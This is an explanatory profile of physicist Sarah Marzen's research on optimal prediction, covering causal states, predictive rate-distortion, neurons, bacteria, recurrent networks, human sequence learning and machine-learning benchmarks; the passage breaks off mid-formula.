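# Sarah E. Marzen: career and research on the theory of prediction

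## Training in physics and the theory of prediction, 2007–2016

Sarah E. Marzen is a physicist at the Claremont Colleges in California who studies how well neurons, people and machines can predict what comes next, and how much memory they need to do it. Most of this work is not about language models, but those models also learn by prediction, in their case of the next piece of text. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) examined the internal workings of transformers, the neural networks behind language models. They used a theory of optimal prediction that Marzen had worked on since graduate school to decide what to look for.

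### From Caltech to Berkeley

Marzen studied physics at the California Institute of Technology from 2007 to 2011 and spent two summers doing research with Rob Phillips, who applies statistical physics to cell biology. According to Marzen's CV, the first summer's research, in 2009, was on information-theoretic models of systems out of equilibrium. In the second summer, Marzen studied cooperativity in receptors, where one molecule binding to a receptor changes the odds that another will. That interest led to a 2013 article with Phillips and Hernan Garcia on Monod-Wyman-Changeux models, which treat a receptor as a molecule that switches between two shapes and assume that binding changes how likely each shape is.

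Marzen did her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, from September 2011 to May 2016, supported by a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship in biophysics and Berkeley's Chancellor's Fellowship. Her adviser, Michael R. DeWeese, works in both physics and neuroscience. Their early work together was on vision, including a 2013 conference talk on how the visual cortex's coding of depth cues might influence how the eyes rotate.

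James Crutchfield, a physicist at another campus, UC Davis, was Marzen's most frequent co-author in these years. He co-authored seven of the papers that Marzen dates to 2014 to 2016, while DeWeese co-authored one, also with Crutchfield. The collaboration probably began before Marzen attended the Santa Fe Institute's complex systems summer school in 2014, since all three had a poster at that year's Cosyne, a neuroscience conference held in late winter. By December, Marzen had co-written a summary of the field, *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems* (Crutchfield, James and colleagues, 2014), with three authors from Davis and one from Berkeley. In autumn 2015, Marzen was the teaching assistant for Crutchfield's graduate course at Davis, Natural Computation and Self-Organization.

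Marzen's dissertation, *Bio-inspired problems in rate-distortion theory*, studies a trade-off that any sensor faces, whether evolved or engineered. Storing more information about the environment brings rewards but takes time, energy and material. The dissertation takes up three cases. One is a method for compressing patches of natural images in a way that respects human perception. Another is sensing in large, fluctuating environments, where the trade-off turns out to depend only on coarse statistics of the environment. *Weak Universality in Sensory Tradeoffs* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2016) builds on that result to suggest that organisms can get by with a hard-wired number of sensory neurons because the statistics that matter change over evolutionary time, not within one lifetime. The remaining case is prediction, which matters most for Marzen's later work.

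### What an observer has to remember

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a visible symbol at each move. An observer who knows exactly how the process works but sees only the symbols can at best keep track of the probability that the process is in each hidden state. These probabilities together are called the belief state, or the "mixed state" in Marzen's earlier papers.

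Shai and colleagues use a small example, a process that repeats 0, 1, random bit, over and over. It has three hidden states: one that always emits 0, one that always emits 1, and one that emits either with equal chance. Before any symbol arrives, the observer gives each state a probability of 1/3. The rule for updating is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where η is the old belief state written as a row of probabilities, **1** is a column of ones, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table with the chance, for each pair of states, of emitting the symbol x while moving from the first to the second. In words: take each state's probability, multiply it by the chance that the state would have emitted the symbol just seen, carry the result over to the state that comes next, and rescale so that everything adds up to 1.

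If the first symbol is a 1, the process could have started in the 1-state or the random-bit state, but not the 0-state. The 1-state always produces a 1 and leads to the random-bit state, so the random-bit state now has a weight of 1/3. The random-bit state produces a 1 half the time and leads to the 0-state, so the 0-state has a weight of 1/6. Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 gives a belief of 2/3 on the random-bit state and 1/3 on the 0-state. The other rows are calculated the same way.

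| Symbols seen | 0-state | 1-state | Random-bit state | Chance the next symbol is 1 | Chance the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether an observer has seen no symbols, "10" or "01". An observer predicting only the next symbol could therefore treat these three situations as one. But the observer's beliefs differ in each, which affects predictions of the symbol after next. That symbol must be 0 after "01" but is probably 1 after "10". Predicting the whole future therefore requires distinguishing all three situations.

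Computational mechanics, the theory that Crutchfield and colleagues developed from the late 1980s, addresses the general case. Marzen (2024), in *Resource-rational reinforcement learning and sensorimotor causal states, and resource-rational maximiners*, describes it as "the study of minimal sufficient statistics of prediction", meaning the least one can remember about the past without predicting any worse. That minimum is the causal state. Two pasts belong to the same causal state when they give the same probabilities for the entire future, so an observer needs to remember only which causal state the past belongs to. In the example, a long enough record always reveals where in the cycle the process is, so there are three causal states, each occupied a third of the time. Remembering the current one takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. This quantity, the entropy of the causal states, is called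 the statistical complexity.

Few processes can be predicted with so little memory. Even an HMM with a few hidden states can have infinitely many causal states, because the observer's uncertainty about the hidden state can take infinitely many forms. Most processes have infinite statistical complexity, so no organism or machine could store the information needed to predict them perfectly.

Rate-distortion theory is for exactly this situation. Claude Shannon introduced it for signals that carry more information than a channel can transmit, and it gives the least memory that keeps error below a chosen level. One picks a measure of error, the distortion, and a tolerable amount of it, D. Then

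R(D) = min I[R; X], over all encodings R of the source X with average distortion no greater than D,

where I[R; X] is the mutual information, the number of bits that the encoding retains about the source. In Marzen's version the source is the past of a process, and the error is predictive distortion, the information about the future that is lost when the past is compressed. Plotting R(D) for a process shows how much prediction each extra bit of memory can buy.

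### Why compressing raw pasts fails

That curve is hard to compute. The usual method tabulated how often each possible past of length M occurs with each possible future of length N, then clustered the pasts into groups that kept as much information about the futures as possible. With two symbols, the table has 2ᴹ rows and 2ᴺ columns, so each additional symbol of past doubles its size. Marzen and Crutchfield set out to avoid this exponential growth, called the "curse of dimensionality," in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014). The *Journal of Statistical Physics* published the paper in 2016 as *Predictive Rate-Distortion for Infinite-Order Markov Processes*.

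One might hope that short sequences would do. Marzen and Crutchfield tested the hope on the Even Process, an HMM with two states that emits 0s and 1s such that the 1s between two 0s always come in even numbers. Its past and future share about 0.918 bits of information, a quantity that the field calls the excess entropy. Capturing 90% of those 0.918 bits takes pasts and futures of eight symbols each, and thus good estimates for roughly ten thousand sequences of length sixteen. Researchers more often used lengths of five or less. An earlier calculation for this same process, with pasts of three symbols and futures of two, had captured only 27%. (Crutchfield was an author of that one as well.)

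An observer of the Even Process who has seen only 1s, however many, cannot tell whether their number so far is odd or even until a 0 appears, and a short window often contains no 0. The shortfall from using finite sequences shrinks like powers λᴹ and λᴺ, where λ comes from the table of transitions between belief states. For the Even Process, the largest relevant λ is about 0.7 in magnitude, which is why eight symbols are needed. For a process with longer memory, λ is closer to 1, and the required length soon exceeds what any computer can tabulate, which by the paper's estimate was about sixteen symbols for a binary process.

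Marzen and Crutchfield's way out was to start from the causal states. The argument has two steps. First, take any scheme for encoding pasts and replace it with one that looks only at the causal state each past belongs to. Predictions are exactly as good as before, because pasts in the same causal state have the same future. And the memory cost cannot go up, since

I[R; past] = I[R; S⁺] + I[R; past | S⁺] ≥ I[R; S⁺],

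where S⁺ stands for the causal states. The term that drops out is whatever the old scheme stored about the past that had no bearing on the future.

The second step groups the futures in the same way. Running the process backwards gives another set of causal states, S⁻, each of which groups futures that imply the same probabilities for the past. These states can replace the futures if the measure of error is an f-divergence, one of a broad family of measures for comparing probability distributions that includes the information measure most of the field used. Compressing the infinite past to predict the infinite future is then the same problem as compressing S⁺ to predict S⁻. For the Even Process, this reduces a table with tens of thousands of entries to one with four.

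The four entries also show that the forward and backward causal states of the Even Process match one to one, so each bit of memory provides exactly one bit of prediction and the curve is a straight line. Calculations from short sequences had instead produced a bent curve and overestimated the memory needed. Crutchfield and two earlier co-authors had proposed reading the bends in such curves as natural scales of description, so the erroneous bend also suggested structure that the process does not have.

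Another example in the paper was a simple chaotic map, observed only by whether each point fell in the left or right half of the interval. The paper ranked the map's four causal states by which is worth remembering first if memory is scarce. This ranking differed from one based on how certain each state makes the next symbol. As in the 0-1-random process, predicting one step ahead is a different task from predicting the future as a whole.

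Marzen and Crutchfield acknowledge that the proofs follow almost directly from the definitions, and they expected readers to find the result unsurprising. Both calculations used exact probabilities and no sampled data, so the gap between the new method and the older one comes entirely from the choice of what to compress. But the comparison favours the new method, which needs an accurate model of the process before it can begin. In the 2014 version of the paper, Marzen and Crutchfield say that inferring such a model from data is very likely NP-hard (for practical purposes, intractable in the worst case), and that the final compression step is known to be NP-hard. They argue that the older method faces the same difficulties, but relies on the assumption, usually unstated, that a short window is a good enough model.

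An imperfect model can be useful even to someone who already has a perfect one, partly because perfect models can be too large to interpret. Experimenters also have a use for imperfect models. To test whether an animal's sensory neurons predict as well as their limited capacity allows, they need to know the best possible performance, and a better method of calculating it lets them use a wider range of stimuli. Processes with infinitely many causal states remained a problem, which Marzen and Crutchfield took up again in a 2017 paper on nearly maximally predictive features. The people they thank in the 2016 version include Paul Riechers, who later co-authored the transformer paper.

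### Spike trains and coins of unknown bias

Marzen's only paper with both DeWeese and Crutchfield, *Time Resolution Dependence of Information Measures for Spiking Neurons* (2015), applies these measures to neurons. Neurons communicate in spikes, and to analyse a recording, researchers normally divide time into bins and write a 1 for each bin with a spike and a 0 for each bin without. The three worked out how the results change as the bins get smaller.

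Some of these measures grow without limit as the time bins shrink. In the models Marzen and her coauthors studied, the intervals between spikes are independent of each other, so only the time since the last spike helps predict what comes next. Shorter bins allow more possible values for that time, and each halving of the bin adds about one bit to the statistical complexity. (The exception is a neuron that fires completely at random, for which the time since the last spike is of no use.) The randomness of the spike train, in bits per second, grows in a similar way. The excess entropy instead approaches a fixed value, between 0.4 and 0.9 bits in the three cases they plotted, though only once the bins were as short as a few hundred microseconds. An observer would therefore have to store an ever more precise time to predict less than one bit. A single figure for the "complexity" of a spike train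 means little unless the bin size is given with it.

When they adjusted for firing rate and plotted the results against the variability of the intervals between spikes, they also found, unexpectedly, that three standard models of a neuron gave essentially the same curves for complexity and predictability. The models differ in how the voltage builds up to a spike. Spike trains with intervals drawn from a gamma distribution, a common choice for fitting real data, did not fall on those curves. Marzen and colleagues suggested that such measures might help researchers decide which kind of model suits a given recording. This was only a proposal, since all of the spike trains were simulated and the three models that agreed are closely related.

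*Signatures of Infinity* (Crutchfield and Marzen, 2015) is about processes for which the excess entropy itself has no limit. It begins with a coin whose bias is drawn at random and then stays fixed for an endless series of flips. Past flips do not help an observer who already knows the bias to predict future ones, but they do help an observer who does not know it, because they give information about the bias. Such a process is nonergodic, which means that one run, however long, will not show the statistics of the whole collection of possible runs.

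How informative is the past? After M flips the uncertainty about the bias has narrowed in proportion to 1/√M, and so the observer has learned about ½ log M about it. If the process has K unknown parameters instead of one, the figure is (K/2) log M. Past and future share whatever both of them reveal about the parameters. To get that amount, add what M past flips reveal to what N future flips reveal, and subtract what all M + N reveal together:

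I[past; future] ≈ (K/2) log [MN / (M + N)].

This never stops growing. With a single unknown bias and a past and future of equal length, each fourfold increase in that length adds about one bit.

William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby had already derived the formula in 2001 and interpreted it as a universal property of learning that reflects the number of parameters a learner has to find. Crutchfield and Marzen's derivation takes only a few lines, which helps their argument by making it clear where the infinity comes from. All of the unbounded memory comes from the initial choice of the coin's bias rather than from the flips. Other processes, including some ergodic ones, have infinite excess entropy for other reasons, and the formula need not apply to them. Crutchfield and Marzen also reexamined a simulation in the 2001 paper that had seemed to show the same growth in a grid of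 interacting magnets. The simulation changed the strengths of the interactions at random every 400,000 steps, so the magnets were, in effect, a series of coins with new biases.

Crutchfield and Marzen accepted that the rate at which the shared information grows is a useful measure of a process's complexity, and suggested using it to estimate how many parameters an unknown process has. They objected only to inferring a mechanism from the growth alone. Their example is also useful in research on language models, because text comes from many sources and a model must infer the source from the text. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, opens with almost the same set-up, two coins of different bias and an observer who sees only the flips, to work out what a transformer trained on such data should represent.

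## Postdoctoral work at MIT on prediction with limited memory, 2016–2019

In 2016 Marzen moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a Physics of Living Systems fellowship, and stayed until August 2019. Marzen's CV names two collaborators there, Nikta Fakhri and Jeremy England. Fakhri is a biophysicist who studies how tiny biological components give rise to living organisms, according to TEDxNewEngland's profile *Nikta Fakhri*. England is a physicist who studies how matter organises itself when continually driven by an outside force. The CV lists one paper with England, *Learning about learning by many-body systems* (2020), which uses a disordered magnet as its example. Magnetic fields from a fixed set are applied to the magnet repeatedly, and the magnet in some sense learns the set. The team measured this learning with a neural network that compresses information, and found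 the method more reliable than thermodynamic measures such as the work a system absorbs.

Most of Marzen's research in these years continued her work from Berkeley. Her CV lists nine journal articles from 2017 through 2019, of which she wrote four alone and Crutchfield co-authored four.

### How many features a predictor needs

The Berkeley method compressed causal states instead of raw pasts, which helps only if there are few enough causal states to list. Most processes have infinitely many. In *Nearly maximally predictive features and their dimensions*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) asked how well a predictor can do with finitely many features, which are groups of pasts that it treats alike. Grouping pasts this way loses some information about the future, and the amount lost is the predictive distortion, d. Specifically, they asked how fast the number of features must grow as d shrinks.

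One option is to remember only the last M symbols, so that each possible sequence of length M is a feature. The number of possible sequences grows roughly as e^(h₀M), which defines the rate h₀. The distortion falls as e^(−λM), so with a larger λ it falls faster as memory gets longer. (In the 2014 paper, λ was instead the factor by which the shortfall shrinks with each symbol.) Reaching a distortion of d takes M = ln(1/d)/λ symbols, and therefore about (1/d)^(h₀/λ) features.

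This can be very wasteful. For the Even Process, where the number of 1s between two 0s is always even, h₀ is about 0.48 and λ about 0.35, so the exponent is about 1.4. Each tenfold cut in distortion therefore multiplies the number of sequences to remember by about 25. Yet the process has only two causal states, and an observer who tracks them predicts it as well as possible.

The other option is to group pasts by the belief state they lead to. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one state. Marzen and Crutchfield divide the space of beliefs into small cubes with sides of length ε, and each cube that contains at least one belief state becomes a feature. Two beliefs in the same cube give nearly the same probability to every hidden state, and so to every future. The information lost by treating them as one shrinks at least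 roughly in proportion to ε.

The number of occupied cubes grows as (1/ε)^D, where D is the box-counting dimension of the belief states. D is 0 for a finite set of points, 1 for a line and 2 for a filled triangle, and a fractal can have any value in between. With ε set in proportion to d, the predictor needs about (1/d)^D features. It can use whichever option is cheaper, so the number of features it needs grows no faster than

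(1/d)^min(h₀/λ, D).

Marzen and Crutchfield plotted the belief states of three processes, with D of about 0.3, 1.8 and 1.9. Under the belief-state bound, cutting the distortion tenfold multiplies the number of features by about 2 when D is 0.3, which takes one more bit of memory, and by about 80 when D is 1.9, which takes a little over six more. Cutting the distortion a thousandfold multiplies the number by about 8 and 500,000 respectively. *Nearly maximally predictive features and their dimensions* also bounds the average number of bits needed to record the current feature, which can be lower because some features occur more often than others.

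The process with the lowest dimension is named "nond" in the supplement. The other two are both "mess3" (now usually written Mess3) with different settings. Mess3 has three hidden states and three symbols, one for each state. At every step it stays in its current state with probability 1 − 2x, or moves to either of the other states with probability x each. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability α, and each of the other symbols with probability (1 − α)/2. Both Mess3 plots use α = 0.6; x = 0.15 gives the dimension of 1.8, and x = 0.05 gives 1.9. When Shai and colleagues took Mess3 from this paper to test a transformer, they kept x = 0.05 but raised α to 0.85, so their fractal is related but not identical to the 2017 ones.

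With x = 0.05, an observer who begins with a probability of 1/3 on each state raises the probability of state A to 0.6 after seeing an A, and to 0.79 after a second A. If the second symbol is a B instead, the probabilities become 0.39 for state A, 0.46 for B and 0.15 for C. The observer never becomes certain, because the process may just have switched states and the symbols are unreliable. Each symbol shrinks the whole triangle of possible beliefs toward one corner, and repeating this produces the smaller and smaller copies of the same pattern that make up the fractal.

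The bound sets an upper limit on how fast the number of features grows when d is small and some finite HMM can generate the process. It does not give the number needed at a particular distortion, and the supplement's argument for the scaling rests partly on plausibility. A tighter bound is possible for nond, which has only a countable set of belief states.

The true requirement can also be far lower than the bound. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, describe an HMM with two hidden states whose belief states form a Cantor set, the fractal left after removing the middle third of a line, then of each remaining piece, and so on. Its dimension is about 0.63, so under the belief-state bound the number of features could quadruple with each tenfold cut in distortion. But the symbols are fair coin flips, so predicting them as well as possible takes no memory. The infinitely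 many beliefs differ only about hidden states that have no effect on what comes next. Jurgens and Crutchfield consider such cases rare and easy to check for.

Measuring the dimension is a separate problem. Jurgens and Crutchfield estimate a related dimension from how random the process is and how much closer together each symbol brings the beliefs. The estimate is too high when different symbols lead to overlapping regions of the triangle. They found an extreme case in the Mess3 family at α = 1/3, where the symbols carry no information about the hidden state. All the belief states then collapse to a single point, but the estimate does not reflect this.

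### What prediction is worth to a bacterium

In *Optimized Bacteria are Environmental Prediction Engines*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2018) worked out what an organism gains from predicting well, for the case of genetically identical bacteria in a changing environment. Such bacteria often differ in phenotype (observable traits). One explanation is bet-hedging. If all of them expressed the phenotype suited to the most likely environment, an unlikely environment could eventually wipe them out.

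In the model, each bacterium has an epigenetic state y, for example a pattern of chemical marks on its DNA, which it can pass on and which holds some information about past environments. At each step it picks a phenotype p at random, with probabilities that depend on y, and that phenotype reproduces at a rate f(p, x) in environment x. A population multiplies from one step to the next, so Marzen and Crutchfield measure its fitness by the expected logarithm of its growth factor. They then solve for the best probabilities, with and without memory. The gain from memory is

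Δr* = I[Y; X],

the information that the epigenetic state carries about the next environment. The reproduction rates drop out of the difference.

Suppose there are two equally common environments, each of two phenotypes survives in a different one, and the environment stays the same from one step to the next 90% of the time. A population without memory does best by splitting evenly between the phenotypes. If it remembers the last environment, it should give 90% of its members the phenotype that survives there and 10% the other. The last environment carries 0.53 bits of information about the next, so memory adds 0.53 doublings per step, which raises the population's growth factor by about 44%.

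John Kelly had derived this kind of result for gamblers, with money in place of bacteria and one winning bet per round. Later work allowed several phenotypes to reproduce in the same environment, but showed only that the gain could not exceed the information. In Marzen and Crutchfield's version, the gain equals the information, provided that the table of reproduction rates is invertible and the formula for the best strategy gives valid, nonnegative probabilities.

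Their other conclusion holds without those conditions. A population grows fastest if its epigenetic states hold everything in the past that helps to predict the environment, but a genome has room for a limited number of marks. They argue that the smallest memory that can hold all this information is the set of causal states, which distinguish pasts by their whole future. A bacterium needs these distinctions even though growth depends only on the next environment, because it has no record of the past to consult. It has to compute its next epigenetic state from the current one and what it now senses, so a distinction it drops today is not available when it matters later.

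Most environments have too many causal states for this to be feasible, and Marzen and Crutchfield expect real bacteria to store compressed versions of them. The model measures the benefits and drawbacks of memory on the same scale, because a cell that carries less material may reproduce faster. It also assumes that bacteria do not change their environment, although real bacteria do when they eat nutrients and secrete molecules.

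The paper has no experimental data, but it proposes exposing evolving populations to partly predictable sequences of antibiotics and checking whether their mix of phenotypes comes to reflect the causal states of the sequence. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) cites the paper for the claim that bacteria are environmental prediction engines. The model shows only that they would be if evolution had optimised them for growth under the model's assumptions.

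### Memory that does not help

In *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks*, Marzen (2017) showed that recurrent networks with good memory can be very bad at prediction. Engineers had often assumed that better memory would improve prediction. The paper is about reservoir computers, recurrent networks whose internal connections stay fixed while training adjusts only the output layer. Much of the theory on designing them used white noise as the input, and the past of white noise is useless for predicting its future.

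In the linear case the network's state follows

x(n+1) = W x(n) + s(n) v,

where s is the input signal, W holds the internal connections and v determines how the input enters. To score memory, take the best linear estimate of the input k steps ago from the network's present state, square its correlation with the true value, and add up the results for all k. Marzen calls the same sum over future inputs the predictive capacity.

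With a single node, W is just a number that says how much of the old state survives each step. For a signal whose correlation with its own past falls by about 10% per step, Marzen's formulas give these values:

| W | Memory capacity | Predictive capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 18.6 | 0.5 |
| approaching 1 | 20.0 | 0 |

As W approaches 1, the node becomes a running average of everything it has received. That average correlates slightly with every past input, and these correlations add up to a high memory score, but the average contains almost no information about the signal's current value. The node predicts this signal best at W = 0, when it stores only the latest input. Marzen notes that this is a little strange, since a node with W = 0 hardly counts as a network.

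The result is less extreme for a signal that mixes slow and fast correlations. Memory capacity is still highest as W approaches 1, but predictive capacity peaks at about 1.65, near W = 0.8. No linear network of any size can exceed 1.652, the limit set by the Wiener filter, which is the best linear predictor with access to the entire past. Networks with random connections needed about five nodes to reliably match this one optimised node.

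Marzen also tried random nonlinear networks on the Even Process, and even those with ten nodes performed worse than a single optimised linear node. Nonlinear networks can in principle beat the linear limit, so this result shows how hard it is to find good connections at random, but it is little evidence of what a trained nonlinear network could do. Predictive capacity is also a limited measure because it counts only linear correlations. By that standard, the best memory for the Even Process is its last symbol alone, even though perfect prediction requires knowing whether the current run of 1s has odd or even length. Marzen says predictive capacity may not be the best quantity to maximise. A later paper, *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks* (2020), derives general upper limits for nonlinear networks from their size and the correlations in the input.

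### Random wiring and noise

If five random nodes can match one carefully chosen node, perhaps evolved sensors don't need careful design and can simply be large. Marzen (2018) tested this idea on sensors with internal noise in *Infinitely large, randomly wired sensors cannot predict their input*. The reservoirs in earlier studies were deterministic, meaning that the current state and input fix the next state, but molecules and cells are never perfectly deterministic.

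The environments were random HMMs, typically with 30 hidden states, that emitted 0s and 1s. Marzen chose them to be hard to predict from recent symbols. The full past of a typical environment gave about 0.3 bits of information about the next symbol, and the latest symbol alone gave about 1% of that. The sensor had N states and moved between them with probabilities that depended on the input. Marzen drew those probabilities at random and calculated how much the sensor's state revealed about the environment's causal state and about the next symbol.

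When every sensor state could lead to every other, larger sensors generally predicted less well. Doubling N roughly halved the sensor's information about the causal state and cut its information about the next symbol to a quarter. With more states, there are more routes from any state to any other, and their random differences average out. The sensor then ends up about equally likely to be in any of its states, whatever the input has been. Marzen supports this with numerical calculations and a plausibility argument, which she says is not a proof. When most transition probabilities were close to zero, predictions improved with size up to a point and then got worse.

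Sensors did much better when each state could lead to only a few others for a given input. Under that condition, larger sensors were more predictive on average, but the average levelled off at about 10% of the available information. Ten-state sensors with optimised connections captured about 20%, and they became nearly deterministic even though the optimisation did not require it. A deterministic sensor with one state for each of the environment's causal states would capture all the available information.

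Noise is known to harm sensors. Marzen found that making a sensor with recurrent connections larger can worsen the harm, whereas a simpler model without such connections improved as it grew. Biologists often explain the size of a sensory system by the resources needed to build and run it. Marzen suggests that noise could also limit size, since beyond some point a larger noisy sensor would predict less even if the extra parts required no resources.

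## Testing how well neurons, people and machines predict at Claremont, 2019–2026

In August 2019 Marzen became an assistant professor of physics in the W. M. Keck Science Department, which three of the Claremont Colleges (Pitzer, Scripps and Claremont McKenna) then shared. She was an associate professor by February 2026.

Sources give her affiliation in several ways, partly because her department changed during these years. Claremont McKenna decided to leave the Keck science department and build its own. Claremont McKenna College's *Keck Science Announcement* says Keck would become a joint department of the other two colleges, Pitzer and Scripps. The Pitzer-Scripps Science Department expected to complete the transition in summer 2025. It took the name Department of Natural Sciences before then, probably in 2024. Pitzer College's *New Department Name Emphasizes Natural Sciences* mentions a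 new building due for completion later in the year of the article, and the colleges planned to open it in autumn 2024. Marzen was already using the new name on a paper dated March 2025.

### Between chance and the best possible score

In an interview for Scripps College's *Spotlight on Faculty*, the year after she arrived, Marzen said that some researchers in her field think humans and other organisms are "really good at prediction", and that she aimed to test that assumption. Her standard for a good predictor is a score well above chance and close to the best achievable. Both comparisons are needed because someone guessing between two equally common symbols is right half the time by luck, and even a perfect predictor makes mistakes if the sequence is partly random. In the process that repeats 0, 1, random bit, the best possible predictor is right five times out of six.

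Marzen gave at least eight talks in 2022 and 2023 under the title "How well do neurons, humans, and artificial neural networks predict?" Much of the work behind them began with a three-year grant of about $600,000 from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which she led from August 2019. According to Scripps College's *Sarah Marzen*, her partners were Vanessa Ferdinand of the University of Melbourne for the human experiments and Joost le Feber of the University of Twente in the Netherlands for the work on living neurons.

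During the same period, according to Marzen's CV, a Templeton Foundation grant of about $250,000 funded a search for signs of intelligence in the sounds of whales and dolphins. Marzen also wrote a paper with E. Dong on how cognitive biases can move a group's opinions from consensus to transient chaos.

### Neurons in a dish

Earlier experiments had shown that cells in the retina predict the movement of objects, but evolution may have wired the retina for that task. In *Prediction in cultured cortical neural networks*, Lamberti, Tripathi and colleagues (2023) asked whether neurons without such wiring can also predict. They took cells from the cortex of newborn rats, separated them, placed about 50,000 on each array of electrodes, and left them for at least three weeks to form new connections.

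The team then stimulated each culture for 20 hours, on average once every five seconds and never twice within one second. Ten cultures received electrical pulses through a single electrode. Another ten, whose neurons carried a gene that made them respond to blue light, received flashes that reached the whole network. Three cultures stopped responding, leaving eight with electrical stimulation and nine with light.

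Only the timing of the stimuli varied. The team drew each interval between stimuli independently from the same distribution, so only the time since the last stimulus could help predict the next one. (The same was true of the model neurons in Marzen's 2015 paper with DeWeese and Crutchfield.) To measure prediction, they calculated the mutual information between a culture's activity at one moment and the stimuli up to two seconds later. They used only the five most informative electrodes, so their figures are lower limits.

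The activity carried information about future stimuli. With electrical stimulation, the amount was roughly constant for stimuli up to a second ahead, peaked at 1.1 seconds, the most common interval, and then fell. Most of this information came from the burst of activity that followed each stimulus. When the team replaced those bursts with activity from quiet periods, the peak disappeared.

Mutual information measures what someone who knew the statistics of the stimuli could work out from the neurons' activity. A network that only reacted to each stimulus would also score well, because a reaction shows that a stimulus has just arrived and that the next is at least a second away. The neurons could therefore "predict" stimuli in this sense without anticipating them.

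Lamberti and colleagues also measured how efficiently the cultures predicted, using a method Marzen and Crutchfield developed during her doctorate. They replaced the whole past with the time since the last stimulus and the whole future with the time until the next. This let them calculate the rate-distortion curve, and from it the most that a culture could predict given how much it remembered. The electrically stimulated cultures reached 66.7% (±8) of that maximum, and the light-stimulated cultures reached 30.4% (±6). Because the maximum depends on how much a culture remembered, one that remembered very little could still score highly if what it remembered was useful for prediction.

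Lamberti and colleagues suggest that electrical stimulation did better because those cultures had formed long-term memories. Electrical pulses measurably changed the connections in the network while light did not, and over the 20 hours prediction came to depend less on short-term memory of recent stimuli. But the total predictive information stayed about the same, and the team could not tell what had made up for the loss. Responses to the electrical pulses also weakened by about half in the last hours. Because a pulse directly reached far fewer neurons than a flash did, the two groups differed in more than whether they had learned. Marzen's CV lists a follow-up paper on NMDA receptors, which Lamberti and colleagues had named as a plausible part of the mechanism.

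### People guessing sequences

Marzen and Ferdinand wanted to know what strategies people used to predict, as well as how well they predicted. They first checked whether an experiment could reveal an observer's strategy. In *Inferring an Observer's Prediction Strategy in Sequence Learning Experiments*, Uppal, Ferdinand and Marzen (2020) tested their method on simulated observers rather than people. Each observer sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses every symbol before it appears. The experimenter must infer the strategy from only the sequence and the guesses.

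Two of the three simulated strategies were Bayesian. The observer considers models in which the next symbol depends on the last R symbols, for various values of R, and prefers models that fit the sequence so far. It also starts with a bias toward simple models, giving each R a weight proportional to

e^(−γ2ᴿ),

where 2ᴿ is the number of different sequences of length R and a larger γ means a stronger bias. One of the Bayesian strategies uses the single best R, and the other averages over all of them. The third strategy, a generalised linear model, gives each of the last few symbols a fixed weight and adds them up. It therefore misses patterns that depend on combinations, such as a 1 that is likely only when the previous two symbols differ.

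All the observers "probability matched", as people and animals often do. An observer who thought that a 1 had a 70% chance of coming next would guess 1 only 70% of the time, so a single guess is weak evidence of what the observer believed. But if unlimited identical observers guess at every step, the share guessing 1 equals the probability they assign to it. Uppal and colleagues proved that in this case their method finds the right strategy, given a long enough sequence from a complex enough source.

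A real experiment cannot test multiple identical copies of a person, and it may collect perhaps 500 guesses from each participant. Uppal and colleagues considered 5,000 prohibitive. With a single observer, the method correctly distinguished Bayesian from linear strategies in all 200 simulated cases. It could not recover the observer's settings, such as γ, and the two Bayesian strategies were almost impossible to tell apart. The method can also select only from the strategies the experimenter has included, and a person may use none of them.

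In March 2024, Marzen, Ferdinand and Yu presented *Humans efficiently predict in a sequence learning task* at a meeting of the American Physical Society. Human participants predicted three artificial sequences with close to the greatest possible efficiency. They appeared to use a Bayesian strategy, though some instead resembled long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a kind of recurrent network in which training adjusts the internal connections as well as the output.

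The October 2024 preprint *Humans are resource-rational predictors in a sequence learning task* defines "efficient". Participants predicted sequences generated by hidden Markov models (HMMs) and received feedback as they went. For each participant, the researchers measured the mutual information between the guesses and the causal state of the sequence, and treated this as the cognitive capacity the person was using. They then compared the person's accuracy with the highest accuracy possible at that capacity.

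Suppose a process has two equally common causal states, one that emits a 1 90% of the time and one that emits a 0 90% of the time. Someone who always knows the state can be right 90% of the time. Someone who misidentifies each state 20% of the time can be right 74% of the time. Their guesses carry 0.28 bits of information about the state, and 74% is the highest accuracy possible with that much information, so they are as efficient as possible. Someone who always guesses 1 in the first state but guesses at random in the second is less efficient. Their guesses carry slightly more information, 0.31 bits, which would allow an accuracy of 75%, but they are right only 70% of the time.

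Most participants came close to the best accuracy for their capacity, though well below the best accuracy overall. By the standard Marzen had described in the interview, they were not especially good predictors, but they made good use of what they retained. One could object that this is an easy test, because the estimate of a person's capacity comes from the same guesses as their accuracy. The researchers partly answer this objection by reporting that participants whose guesses carried more information also did significantly better on a separate working memory test, in which they had to recall strings of digits.

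### Machines on processes of known difficulty

To test machines, Marzen returned to the harder standard of the best score that any predictor could achieve. In *Complexity-calibrated benchmarks for machine learning reveal when prediction algorithms succeed and mislead* (2024), Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield point out that nobody knows this score for language, video or climate data, so a low error rate on such data may still be far from the minimum. They therefore generated sequences for which they could calculate the best possible score.

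Computational mechanics supplies the calculation. The ε-machine of a process is an HMM whose hidden states are the causal states. Given the current state and the symbol it emits, only one next state is possible, so an observer who has once worked out the state never loses track of it. The best guess is then whichever symbol is more likely from that state. The lowest possible error rate is therefore

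P_min = Σ p(σ) [1 − max p(x|σ)],

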